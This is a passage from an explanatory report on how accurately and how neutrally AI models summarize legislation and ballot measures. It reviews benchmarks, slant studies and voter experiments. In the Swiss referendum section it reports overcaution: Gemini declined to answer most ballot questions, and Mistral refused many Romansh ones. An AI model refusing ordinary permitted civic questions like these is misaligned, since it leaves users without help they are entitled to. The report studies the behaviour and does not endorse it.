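| Missed link to another law | The Massachusetts petition would also have cut the tax on most long-term capital gains | The tax on wages, interest and dividends would fall |
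| Invented content | The rent bill creates no new agency | A state board would hear tenants' complaints |

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Anyone who reads the rent bill can see that it creates no state board, but spotting the Massachusetts error also required checking the tax code.

Leaving out an exception is an error only if the omission would change a reader's understanding. Researchers who count dropped exceptions therefore have to judge which ones matter, and careful people may disagree.

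### Fifty versions of one law

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance within a federal framework. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months a year comparing the states' rules and publish the results as 200 pages of tables.

In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions with the lawyers' entries as the correct answers. One question is whether a given state defines "employer" differently from federal law, and another is whether people there can choose to pay state income tax directly out of their benefits.

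The researchers gave the yes-or-no questions to five models from 2024. In some runs, the model answered from memory. In others, software first searched the states' unemployment statutes and regulations for the five passages closest to the question and added the sections containing them to the prompt, a method called retrieval. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models, with the search method that worked best.

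| Model | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.4% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.4% | 71.6% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers ran only with retrieval and a different search method, got 69.2 and 60.0 percent.

These results are even weaker than they look. Judging from the reported scores, the right answer was "yes" for about 42 percent of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 58 percent. All three models scored lower than that when answering from memory. With retrieval, the best model scored only 14 points higher than that program.

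The models' most common mistake was to say that a state had a rule when it didn't. Retrieval helped them recognize 81 percent of the rules that existed, up from 52 percent, but only 57 percent of their "yes" answers were right. False "yes" answers made up roughly three-quarters of the remaining mistakes.

Gemini, for example, wrongly found a difference between the Colorado and federal thresholds for who counts as an "employer." Colorado's definition covers anyone who employed at least one person for part of the day on 20 days in a year, each in a different week. The federal definition uses nearly the same words, but Gemini read Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

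Better searching would fix only some of these errors. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand and found the search had retrieved the right section 93 percent of the time. The models cited the right section 73 percent of the time, and about a fifth of the answers that cited it were still wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests the models often misread text they were given. Asking them to reason step by step and cite a source raised average accuracy by less than two points.

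### Whether AI can simplify a state's code

Ohio officials have claimed to cut five million words, a third of the state's code, with the help of an AI tool from the consulting firm Deloitte. Hariri and Ho, who worked with a state that wanted to simplify its unemployment law, concluded that models could help with early research but were far from able to do the whole job.

The results support that conclusion for the models tested. Before deleting a rule as a duplicate, someone has to know that it matches another rule. A model that misreads Colorado's definition could recommend rewriting a provision that already agrees with federal law. Treating two different rules as the same would be worse, because it could remove a protection that people rely on.

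LaborBench tests whether a model can tell what a law provides, not whether it can rewrite or delete provisions, so it doesn't show that Ohio's cuts were wrong. A tool that wrongly flags one provision in three could still save lawyers time if they read every provision before cutting it. The number of words removed doesn't show whether anyone read the provisions first.

### A better tool and a flawed answer key

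Some of the apparent mistakes on LaborBench turned out to be errors by the lawyers. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions to test STARA, a legal research tool that some of them had helped develop. Before asking a language model whether a provision is relevant, STARA adds the definitions, cross-references and parent sections that the provision depends on, which should help with lost definitions and missed links.

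STARA got 83 percent of the answers right. Two commercial tools that promise fifty-state surveys did much worse: Westlaw AI got 58 percent and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. (The test didn't cover LexisNexis's bill summaries.)

STARA answered "yes" 181 times when the lawyers' tables implied "no". The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. The lawyers had missed, for example, programs or authorizing laws in five states that let unemployed people start a business while collecting benefits. With these corrections, STARA's accuracy rose to 92 percent.

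The corrections affect about 8 percent of the questions, so a perfect system would have scored about 92 percent against the original tables. The measured accuracy of the 2024 models could be off by up to eight points in either direction. The corrected figure for STARA is probably slightly too high, because the researchers looked for errors only where STARA and the tables disagreed. If both missed the same rule, STARA's answer was counted as correct.

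Of the other 46 false "yes" answers, two cited the wrong state's law and 44 misread a provision, often an expired rule that remains in the code. For example, STARA reported that Michigan calculates benefits from a worker's average weekly wage, but the provision it cited applies only to claims for benefit years that began before October 2000. The researchers share the blame because their question didn't specify whether expired rules counted, but a voter who got the same answer would still have the wrong formula.

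Other errors confused one legal power with another. A Michigan law lets the state share information with the federal agency that runs food stamps. STARA wrongly treated this as permission to deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI made 20 errors on the same question across the states, sometimes because it had found a law about deducting child support. Lexis+ AI tended to miss rules, and gave different answers to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all states at once.

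Even 92 percent accuracy would be low for a summary, because all of its statements need to be correct. If a summary made five statements and each had an independent 92 percent chance of being correct, about a third of summaries would contain an error. The comparison is rough because a model summarizing one bill doesn't have to search fifty codes and so should do better on each statement, but it also has to decide which statements to make.

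### Explaining the law to ordinary readers

LaborBench questions have one-word answers. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, tested a task closer to a summary, asking four models to explain articles of Vietnamese law in simple terms and give a practical example. Each prompt included the article's full text. Le chose 60 difficult articles, 20 each from the penal code, the civil code and the land law, and ran every prompt twice, for a total of 120 explanations from each model.

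Five law students scored the explanations for accuracy, and 253 people without legal training scored them for readability. The students also counted nine types of error:

- leaving out a core element of the rule
- leaving out an exception
- inventing information
- misinterpreting a legal term
- oversimplifying the rule
- failing to include information from another article that the text refers to
- contradicting an earlier statement in the same answer
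- giving an irrelevant example
- giving a relevant example with the wrong legal result

| Model | Accuracy (out of 5) | Readability (out of 5) | All errors | Dropped exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.71 | 4.78 | 196 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.65 | 4.41 | 141 | 23 |
| Grok-1 | 4.39 | 4.93 | 89 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 3.78 | 4.55 | 168 | 22 |

Claude 3 Opus scored highest on accuracy and Grok-1 scored highest on readability, but Grok-1 made the fewest errors and Claude 3 Opus made more than twice as many. The error counts are therefore evidence against the trade-off Le sees between accuracy and readability.

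The same students produced both results, so the conflict comes from the measures. The accuracy score gave 40 percent of the weight to preserving the core rule, 30 percent to completeness, 20 percent to clarity and 10 percent to the relevance of the example. An explanation could misinterpret one term, as Claude 3 Opus did 41 times, and still score well on the rest, even if a reader's case depended on that term.

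GPT-4o's most common error was oversimplification, with 48 cases. It often reduced a rule with several conditions to a maxim, an obvious risk when someone asks for plain language.

Dropped exceptions are the most consistent problem in the data. Each of the four models left out an exception 19 to 23 times, or about once in every six explanations, but they differed greatly on other errors. Grok-1 dropped 21 exceptions, which doesn't fit Le's description of it as the safest of the four, with failures that come almost entirely from its examples.

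Across all four models, the most common error was an example with the wrong legal result, which the students found 110 times. Official summaries rarely contain examples, but voters ask chatbots for them. If a voter asks how the rent bill would affect a tenant paying $1,000 a month, a model could restate the bill correctly but get the tenant's new rent wrong.

The students recorded no case in which any model failed to bring in another article it needed. This is weak evidence that the models catch such links, because each prompt contained only one article. The chosen articles may rarely have depended on others, or the students may have overlooked the failures.

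All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current models make these errors. The list of error types is more likely to remain useful, as is the finding that a high accuracy score does not guarantee a low error count.

### Asking about a measure without supplying the text

A voter can paste a bill into a chatbot or ask about it by name. Given only the name, the model has to rely on its training data or a web search and may answer without the bill's text. It can also find the wrong version, because pages describing a bill as introduced often stay online after a committee has rewritten it.

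People who build chatbots for ballot measures try to prevent misstatements by giving the model a source. The chatbot that Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested in California drew on the state's official voter guide. Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built *CivicChats*, which uses Ballotpedia's information about each measure and can also search the web. But a model that works from a description can repeat its mistakes. If the description had left out the Massachusetts capital gains cut, a chatbot relying on it would probably have left it out too.

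Neither project reports how often its chatbot misstates the law. Ash and colleagues tested what voters learned. The CivicChats team uses a second model to check conversations for qualities such as tone and even-handedness, and plans to test how well users understand a ballot measure.

The large audits of general chatbots in 2026 don't fill the gap either:

- In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put 20 questions about each of ten states to six chatbots with web search. None of the questions concerned the content of a ballot measure.
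- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers registration, election dates, voting methods, candidates and vote counting.
- Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes an audit of 151,872 answers from seven AI services, on candidates and voting rules.

Voters therefore have no measured error rate for chatbot answers to the question "What would this proposition do?" Overall accuracy on polling places or candidates is not a substitute. A few answers in the June audit are still relevant because they show how chatbots with web search handle exceptions and changes in state law.

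Utah asks mail voters to write four digits from an identification number on their ballot. In 2026, officials can still count a ballot without the digits if they can verify the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots directly about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this alternative. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only four of the nine answers that mentioned the digits explained the alternative. The chatbots could evidently find the exception but often left it out when the question wasn't about the digits. People who ask for a summary are likewise exposed to such omissions, because they don't yet know which exceptions to ask about.

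Models can be wrong about which rule is currently in force. In Arizona, a temporary law gives voters five calendar days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but five of the six chatbots gave the older deadline of five business days in at least one answer. STARA had made the reverse mistake in Michigan by treating an expired rule as current. A bill summary can make either mistake if the bill has a delayed start, an expiry date or a temporary provision.

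### What has improved and what remains unmeasured

Newer systems seem better at finding the relevant law and stating simple facts about it. STARA was much more accurate on LaborBench than the 2024 models, though its design may explain as much of the gain as a better language model does. In autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9 percent of Google's AI answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's. It found none in early 2026, but the two rounds used different questions and states, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Many of the later answers were still incomplete.

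Invented provisions also seem uncommon when a system has to cite a section that someone can check. None of STARA's 181 disputed answers relied on an invented provision. The older models in the Vietnam study invented information 71 times in 480 explanations, even though they had the text. But much of it was in the examples, which STARA didn't have to write.

AI models still have trouble with exceptions and conditions. Afane and colleagues found that all three tools they tested still misinterpreted exceptions and confused related legal concepts. The Utah answers, which came from models released in 2026, suggest that a chatbot that can state an exception may still leave it out of a general explanation.

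None of these studies counted how often "may" became "must". Missed links to other laws are also largely unmeasured, since Le's figure of zero isn't credible evidence and LaborBench reports no separate figure for them. There is therefore no evidence on whether newer models have become better or worse at avoiding the error that removed the Massachusetts tax cut from the ballot.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, includes a test of how well models summarize bills, using 3,269 from Congress and 1,237 from California. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each summary with a reference summary and scores it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content. Developers can repeat such a test cheaply whenever a new model appears. But if the reference omits a change that a bill would make through another law, a summary with the same omission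 can still get full marks.

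## Whether officials and models slant their summaries

How often officials slant their summaries is a useful baseline for judging models. The most careful evidence on officials comes from California, where the attorney general writes ballot labels of up to 75 words.

### Students judge the attorney general's labels

Critics in California have long complained that attorneys general word ballot labels to help their own party. Elmendorf and Spencer (2013), in *Are Ballot Titles Biased?*, tested this complaint on 90 of the 185 labels that six attorneys general wrote between 1974 and 2010. Their raters were 332 students, most from California, with 77 from Utah to include more conservatives. Each student read the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's analysis of a measure, then checked the measure's label for four kinds of bias. The students did not know who had written either text.

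| Kind of bias | What students looked for | Share of ratings that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective information | Including or omitting facts in a way that could change an uninformed voter's vote | 57% |
| Prejudicial language | Colorful or symbolic words that could sway voters through emotion | 35% |
| Argument | A case for or against the measure | 33% |
| Other | Any other tilt | 30% |

Students identified at least one kind of bias in 74 percent of the 996 ratings. The instructions had primed them to look for bias, which may have raised that figure. A 75-word label also has to leave out most of an analysis that fills one to three pages, and nearly any omission could change somebody's vote. The students saw no labels of the same length by the Legislative Analyst, so the study can't show how much of this bias a neutral author would have avoided.

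The study offers better evidence on whether the bias followed party interests. An attorney general who slanted labels strategically would do so most in close contests and on measures that divided the parties. But neither the closeness of the contest nor party division noticeably changed how often students saw bias.

The bias did lean slightly the way a partisan would want. Under Democratic attorneys general, students were about 12 points less likely to say the bias favored a "yes" vote when the measure was very conservative than when it was very liberal. Under Republicans, the difference was about 1 point. This gap of nearly 12 points could easily be chance, but the true gap could be as large as 46 points, so Elmendorf and Spencer neither confirmed the complaint nor ruled it out.

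They also checked whether attorneys general used difficult language to confuse weaker readers. Republicans wrote harder labels for very conservative measures in close contests, but not for very liberal ones, and Democrats' labels were slightly harder overall. The sample included only two Republicans, so this is weak evidence of a strategy. Particular labels, such as the one for Proposition 39, can still deserve criticism even though the average pattern is weak.

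When raters in the study saw bias in one direction, they said it favored a "yes" vote about 70 percent of the time. That may be because a short label describes what a measure would do and has little room for drawbacks. If so, labels could slant toward the proposal more often than toward a party.

Students who would vote for a measure were also about 11 points less likely than its opponents to see selective information, the most common complaint, in the label. Their own views made little difference to whether they saw an argument or loaded language. California judges have mostly policed wording. In 2010, for example, an appeals court replaced "reforms" with "changes" in the label for a measure on primary elections. Elmendorf and Spencer suspect that judges avoid ruling on which information a label includes because their own preferences would be more likely to affect the result.

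### Tests on news articles

Most research on slant in models' summaries uses news articles. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used 20,344 of them, on abortion, guns, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now obsolete, wrote ordinary, pro-Democratic and pro-Republican summaries of each article. The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to tell the ordinary summaries from each partisan set. If a classifier made many errors, the two sets were similar.

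Their index is the Democratic classifier's accuracy minus the Republican classifier's, so a negative number means the ordinary summaries were closer to the Democratic versions. It averaged −2.8 percentage points. On guns, it ranged from −9.5 for Google's PaLM 2 to +1.3 for Vicuna, an open model.

This difference is small, and it could have causes other than slant in the ordinary summaries. The classifiers averaged only about 55 percent accuracy for the Democratic versions and 58 percent for the Republican ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model may have exaggerated its Republican voice, which would make its ordinary summaries look Democratic by comparison. The articles may also have leaned left, and a faithful summary would then lean left too.

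Researchers can avoid that last problem by controlling what the model reads. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models summarize 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, then compared the summaries with left- and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The summaries most similar to both sides' coverage were a little closer to the right's, while those with moderate similarity were closer to the left's.

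Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarize equal numbers of articles from left, center and right outlets about the same event. A balanced summary should score about a third for each leaning. According to the researchers' classifier, the center got between 4 and 22 percent, and the right got more than the left in 10 of the 13 models, including the largest model in each of the three families. The smaller Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned left the most.

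Yet *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to slant their summaries tended to err toward the center. Nine models summarized 1,000 articles under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro labeled the results. When a summary meant to lean left or right missed its target, Gemini usually labeled it centrist. Most models also had more trouble writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with 85 percent of its left-leaning summaries and 61 percent of its right-leaning ones, while xAI's Grok 4 succeeded with 95 and 83 percent.

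For the "faithful" summaries, which are the closest to what a voter would ask for, Gemini's label matched the original article's at most 44 percent of the time. The mismatches could mean that the summaries lost the articles' political slant or that Gemini mislabeled them, and this test can't separate the two. When Kennedy and colleagues asked the nine models to label 12,000 original articles, even the best was right only 48 percent of the time. All the commercial models, including Gemini, overused "center", so Gemini might have called many of the originals centrist as well.

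*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares human and model summaries for framing, meaning wording or emphasis that steers readers toward one interpretation of an event. One BBC article was about a study of meat labeling in South Africa. The human summary reported which meats had been sold as burgers and sausages, whereas a model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

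Across 15,499 one-sentence summaries from 27 systems, several of the larger models framed the news more often than human writers did. Human writers framed political news about 53 percent of the time, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. Three OpenAI models did most of the labeling, and the researchers adjusted the rates using 320 summaries that an expert had labeled. The rates measure how often framing occurs but not which side it helps, and some stories, such as one about a meat scandal, have no obvious connection to a party.

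*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) concluded that AI summaries can remove some of the slant from news. AI summaries could still contain more framing than human ones, because the original article can be more slanted than either summary.

### Who drops out of a parliamentary debate

European Parliament debates are closer to legislation than news is, and omissions from their summaries are easier to count because each speech has a known speaker and party. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers.

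The researchers first needed a better way to score the summaries. In their toy example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A standard similarity measure scored a legitimate paraphrase at 0.62, lower than a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions (0.72) and one that left Ringo out (0.71). So the researchers used another model to reconstruct what each summary attributed to each speaker, then compared that with the person's actual speech. On this measure, the paraphrase scored 0.56 and the two bad summaries scored about 0.5. Three experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

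Speaking order had the largest effect. The two Claude models covered early speakers best, while two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored the end of the debate and left out many people in the middle. GPT-5 was least affected by speaking order. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly reduce this bias.

Changing the procedure worked better. The model first summarized each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. In the full version, it then combined all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another and so on, before writing the final text. Judging by the study's regression results, this nearly erased the effect of speaking order for Phi-4 and cut it by more than half for Claude Sonnet 4. Fairness improved partly because the summaries covered the first speakers less well. A shorter version,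 which skipped the combining step, did little for the Claude models and increased the small models' bias toward late speakers.

Summarizing in stages didn't remove the other two gaps. Speakers of less common languages fared worse than English speakers, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some content, and there were few speeches in the rarest languages, so the models may not be the only cause.

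The party gap matters most for neutrality. Summaries covered left-of-center parties more fully, most clearly when the Claude models wrote them. Phi-4 showed the same gap, but only once the staged method had stopped it from leaving out so many speakers. The summaries differed mainly in how much of a speech they kept, rather than in whether they distorted it, so a reader could check every sentence and find no errors.

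The parties' politics may not have caused this gap. The party analysis adjusted for speaking order, but members of one party may have given longer speeches or made more specific proposals, which are easier to summarize. The researchers had no human summaries for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a parliamentary clerk would have produced the same gap.

For someone summarizing a bill, the effect of order may be the bigger worry. Exemptions and penalties are often in the middle of a long bill. Omitting them because of their position would not be politically motivated, but it would favor whichever side wanted voters not to hear about them.

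### Why the results conflict

| Study | Text | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay and colleagues | News on five divisive issues | Similarity to the model's own partisan summaries | Slightly Democratic |
| Huang and colleagues | Equal numbers of left, center and right articles | A classifier's score for each leaning | Little center, and usually more right than left |
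| Kennedy and colleagues | Articles with left, center or right labels | Gemini's label for each summary | Drift to the center |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | BBC articles | Whether the summary had any framing | Often more than human writers |
| Cunningham and colleagues | European Parliament debates | How much of each speech survived | Fuller coverage of left-of-center parties |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define "center". Vijay and colleagues define neutral as equally far from two partisan voices that the model itself generated. Huang and colleagues used ratings of publishers, so every article gets its outlet's label of left, center or right, whatever it contains. A classifier that rarely identifies centrist text and a judge that labels almost everything centrist could report opposite problems with the same summary.

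The models and topics also differ. PaLM 2 and Vicuna leaned in opposite directions on guns, and Huang and colleagues found different leanings in different sizes of the same model. Prompts matter too, since asking for a "centrist" summary is different from asking for a faithful one. Length may explain the conflicting findings on order. Huang and colleagues found that the order of the articles made no difference, but they used about four articles per event and fewer than 5,000 words in all, while a European debate had about 25 speeches.

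News summaries are also a poor guide to bill summaries. A journalist has already chosen a story's quotations and adjectives, and a summary can inherit slant from them. Apart from a flattering title or a statement of purpose, a bill gives a model little slant to copy, though the model can still add its own through selection and word choice. The rates in the news studies could therefore be too high for bills. They could also be too low, because a model has to reword a statute far more than a news story.

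### A model's opinions and its summaries

People often predict slant from a model's political opinions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews studies that gave models political questionnaires and mostly found left-of-center answers. It also points out that the questionnaires were designed for people and don't reflect how anyone uses a model at work.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares such answers with models' decisions on actual Swiss proposals. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before an election and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. As in earlier research, the models generally agreed most with the left and least with the right. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums from 2021 to 2026, based on the government's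 official booklets. Gemini refused so often that only the other eight could be compared.

On the questionnaire, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referendums, they agreed more with the Centre party, by 22 points. A model's place on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it agreed with on the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

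Some of this shift may have little to do with left-right politics. Swiss left-wing parties recommend a "yes" more often, so a model that tends to reject change will look less left-wing when it votes. Grok voted "yes" on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The formats also differed, with four possible answers on the questionnaire and two in the referendums. Some models may also have memorized the results, since GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome on 47 of the 48 votes.

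Some models answered differently depending on the language and detail of the text they were given. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98 percent of the votes, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted "yes" on 17 percent of the proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. Adding background and both sides' arguments to the brief summary seldom changed a vote, except for Grok, whose share of "yes" votes rose from 6 to 25 percent. Gemini declined to answer 98 percent of the time with the brief German text and 13 percent with the full booklet.

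Barmettler didn't ask for summaries, so the study doesn't show whether these models slant them. The models' questionnaire answers might suggest a slant to the left, and their votes a centrist slant or, in Grok's case, a slant against any change. But a model could describe a proposal fairly however it would vote on it. The European debates suggest that a model can also give one side fuller coverage without expressing an opinion.

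### What a direct test on bills would need

No published study seems to have compared the political slant of models' summaries of bills with that of summaries written by people. A good study would use pairs of bills from opposite sides, each with a provision that its supporters would rather not advertise. For example, tenants' groups support the invented rent bill but would rather not advertise section 4, which overrides stricter local limits. It could be paired with a bill that landlords support, which ends rent limits but charges landlords a new registration fee.

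If a model leaves out section 4 but mentions the fee, it has favored tenants' groups both times. If it leaves out both, it has favored the supporters of each bill, which is a slant toward "yes" rather than toward a party. Nobody could tell these two slants apart from the rent bill alone. Paired-prompt tests apply the same idea to a user's requests.

Before seeing any summaries, lawyers from both sides would list each bill's main provisions and legal effects and agree on who would want each one mentioned. Researchers could then count how many of these the summaries kept, as Cunningham and colleagues did with speeches, and judge wording and order separately. They would need to include long bills and check for legal errors first, so that they didn't count a mistake about the fee as a political choice.

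The test would also need official summaries of the same bills at the same length, mixed in with the models' so that readers didn't know who had written each one. Without that comparison, readers might find bias in three-quarters of a model's summaries, and nobody would know whether officials did better. Readers should come from both parties and say which side any bias helps, because their own views affect what they notice.

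Finally, the study would have to be large. Elmendorf and Spencer had 666 ratings with a usable direction of bias, and calculated that they would have needed 5,128 to confirm a partisan effect of about the size they saw. At ten ratings per summary, that would take more than 500 summaries, even if every reader found some bias.

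## Whether wording changes what readers understand and how they vote

California's Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, had two official descriptions. The petition version described a limit on marriage, while the 2008 ballot version said the measure would eliminate same-sex couples' right to marry. In the summer of 2010, two political scientists used both descriptions to test whether wording could change votes.

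Researchers asked 6,101 Americans in an online panel how they would vote on Proposition 8 and on a measure to lift a ban on public funding for abortion. Each person saw one of two descriptions of each measure, chosen at random. Some also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups. The wording changed people's answers enough to affect an election, even on these contentious subjects. But it mattered far less to people who had seen the endorsements, probably because knowing who supports a measure is a quick way to judge whose interests it serves.

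Some participants may have thought the two descriptions referred to different policies, in which case the wording changed what they understood as well as how they felt. Few would have looked at the measure's full text to check. In a smaller follow-up in 2012, 6 percent of people clicked on a clearly visible link to the full text directly below the summary.

The survey gave people the endorsements, but real voters have to come across them. In *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom*, Burnett and McCubbins describe voters' use of endorsements on three ballot measures as "limited". Endorsements may therefore give less protection in an election than they did in the survey.

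### A tax warning on Texas ballots

A change in Texas law provides evidence from real votes. School districts there borrow money for buildings by issuing bonds. Voters must approve these bonds, which are repaid mostly through property taxes. Since 2019, the state has required the sentence "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE" on every school bond question, but not on those for other local bonds.

Heller and Lyon (2026), in *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment*, compared the change in results for school bonds with the change for other municipal bonds and attributed the difference to the sentence. They estimated that the sentence made school bonds 9.1 points less likely to pass, and the "yes" vote fell by 7.5 points. A further comparison with North Carolina suggested that the drop wasn't due to the pandemic turning voters against schools in particular.

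The fall in the passage rate came entirely from November elections, where the "yes" vote dropped by 12.5 points. More people vote in November, and they tend to be younger and to know less about local questions, so they may rely more on the ballot's wording. But Texas also protects homeowners aged 65 and over from increases in these taxes, so younger voters have more reason to care about the warning. The election results can't separate the two explanations.

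Heller and Lyon also ran two survey experiments with imaginary bonds, in which the same sentence reduced support by about 10 to 12 points. In the Texas survey, some people saw the projected tax increase per $100,000 of home value instead of that sentence. The table compares each version with a question that didn't mention property tax.

| Statement about property tax | Change in support |
|---|---|
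| "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE" | −12.0 points |
| A figure showing a small increase | No clear change |
| A figure showing a large increase | −18.4 points |

So whether the warning helps voters depends on the size of the tax. If the increase is small, about 12 in every 100 people oppose the bond after reading the vague sentence but would have supported it with the actual figure. If the increase is large, about 18 in 100 support a bond with no tax statement that they would oppose if they knew the figure, and the vague sentence reduces this to about 6. (These are net numbers, since some people may have moved the other way.)

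The sentence also changed what people thought about. Texans who saw it were 16 points more likely to say they had considered property taxes, and about 12 points less likely to mention the condition of school buildings. The warning therefore slants the question toward the costs. Stating the amount is better than leaving out the tax, because people who saw the small figure also thought more about property taxes but didn't become less supportive.

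### Hard words

Difficult language can reduce the votes for a measure even if the wording contains no argument against it. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. Reading something difficult feels unpleasant, and people may mistake that feeling for doubts about the subject.

This research reached the Idaho Supreme Court in the dispute over the abortion-rights initiative. The sponsors hired Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, to assess the official wording. In *Declaration of Dr. Hillary C. Shulman, Ph.D*, Shulman (2025) described her team's work on more than 75 real ballot measures, which found that people were less likely to support measures with highly complicated language. The team had also tracked registered voters' eye movements as they read ballot measures. Difficulty reading was associated with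 lower support, and the reading patterns corresponded to real election results. That correspondence is weaker evidence, because measures that are hard to read may also deal with less popular subjects.

A randomized experiment that Shulman attached to the declaration avoids this problem, though it wasn't about ballots. She and three colleagues had 650 people read about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D printing of living tissue. Half saw paragraphs with ten technical terms each, and the others saw simpler explanations. On a seven-point scale for ease of reading, readers gave the technical version an average of 4.57 and the simple one 5.27. Definitions that appeared when readers moved the mouse over a term did not make the text feel easier.

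People who found the text harder also resisted its message more and supported the technologies less. This chain of reactions lowered support by only 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, so a few hard words probably won't defeat a popular measure. The effect on participation may matter more. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which easier wording increased people's interest in politics and their confidence that they could understand it. Voters without that confidence may skip the question.

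Shulman's main target in Idaho was the fiscal impact statement. It said that the initiative would not affect tax revenue, that costs "associated with the Medicaid and prisoner populations may occur", and that voters should "see Idaho Codes 20-237B and 56-255". It estimated the cost at less than $20,000 a year, then gave the state's Medicaid budget as about $850 million.

Her best point was about the code sections. Voters can't look them up in the booth, and Idaho law tells officials to avoid legal and technical terms whenever possible. She also warned that people who skim would notice the $850 million and assume the initiative was expensive. That is plausible, but she had not tested the statement on Idaho voters. She called the impression that the initiative would cost money "inaccurate", even though the statement included a small estimated cost.

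Her argument about the titles went well beyond her evidence. She objected to "fetus viability" because the usual medical term is "fetal viability", and predicted that the singular noun "fetus" would make readers think about individual blame. One of the experiments she relied on was about retirement planning. She also said the phrase's "only purpose" was to bias voters, but experiments on readers can't establish why a phrase was chosen. The court did replace the short title, but it did so because the title left out information.

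If hard wording lowers support by itself, simplifying a measure will tend to raise support. Opponents could call that a slant toward "yes", but restoring the hard words would be a strange way to achieve neutrality, because a "no" from someone who didn't understand the question is not informed opposition. The main danger is that a model could favor one party, even without loaded words, by summarizing that party's bills in easier language than the other's.

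### BallotBot against the voter guide

The BallotBot experiment tested whether a chatbot could help voters understand ballot measures. In October 2024, Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each person one of three propositions. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let cities expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes.

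Half the participants could consult the state's voter guide on screen. The others could ask questions of BallotBot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and drew its answers from the same guide. Everyone then took a five-question quiz with their source still open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide, and the other three required information from further in.

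A second survey about a week later repeated the quiz without either source and asked people how they planned to vote and why. A third, after the election, asked whether and how they had voted.

| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, basic questions | 82% | 81% |
| Correct answers, in-depth questions | 76% | 89% |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
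| Opened information on another proposition | 7% | 12% |
| Correct answers a week later | 66% | 66% |
| Voted on the assigned proposition | 85% | 84% |

Only the differences in the second, third and fourth rows are statistically significant. BallotBot cut wrong answers to in-depth questions by more than half compared with a guide that covers each proposition in four or five pages.

Some of that gain may have come from the quiz itself. Judging by the usage logs, people pasted a quiz question into BallotBot in about 35 percent of their messages. A voter at home has no list of good questions and may never think to ask about an exemption. About 11 percent of the time, BallotBot reported that it couldn't find an answer, which is frustrating but better than inventing one.

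BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Ash and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users judged their own performance better. But this kind of overconfidence fell by 13.6 points and wrong answers fell by 13.7, so users may have just had fewer wrong answers to be sure about.

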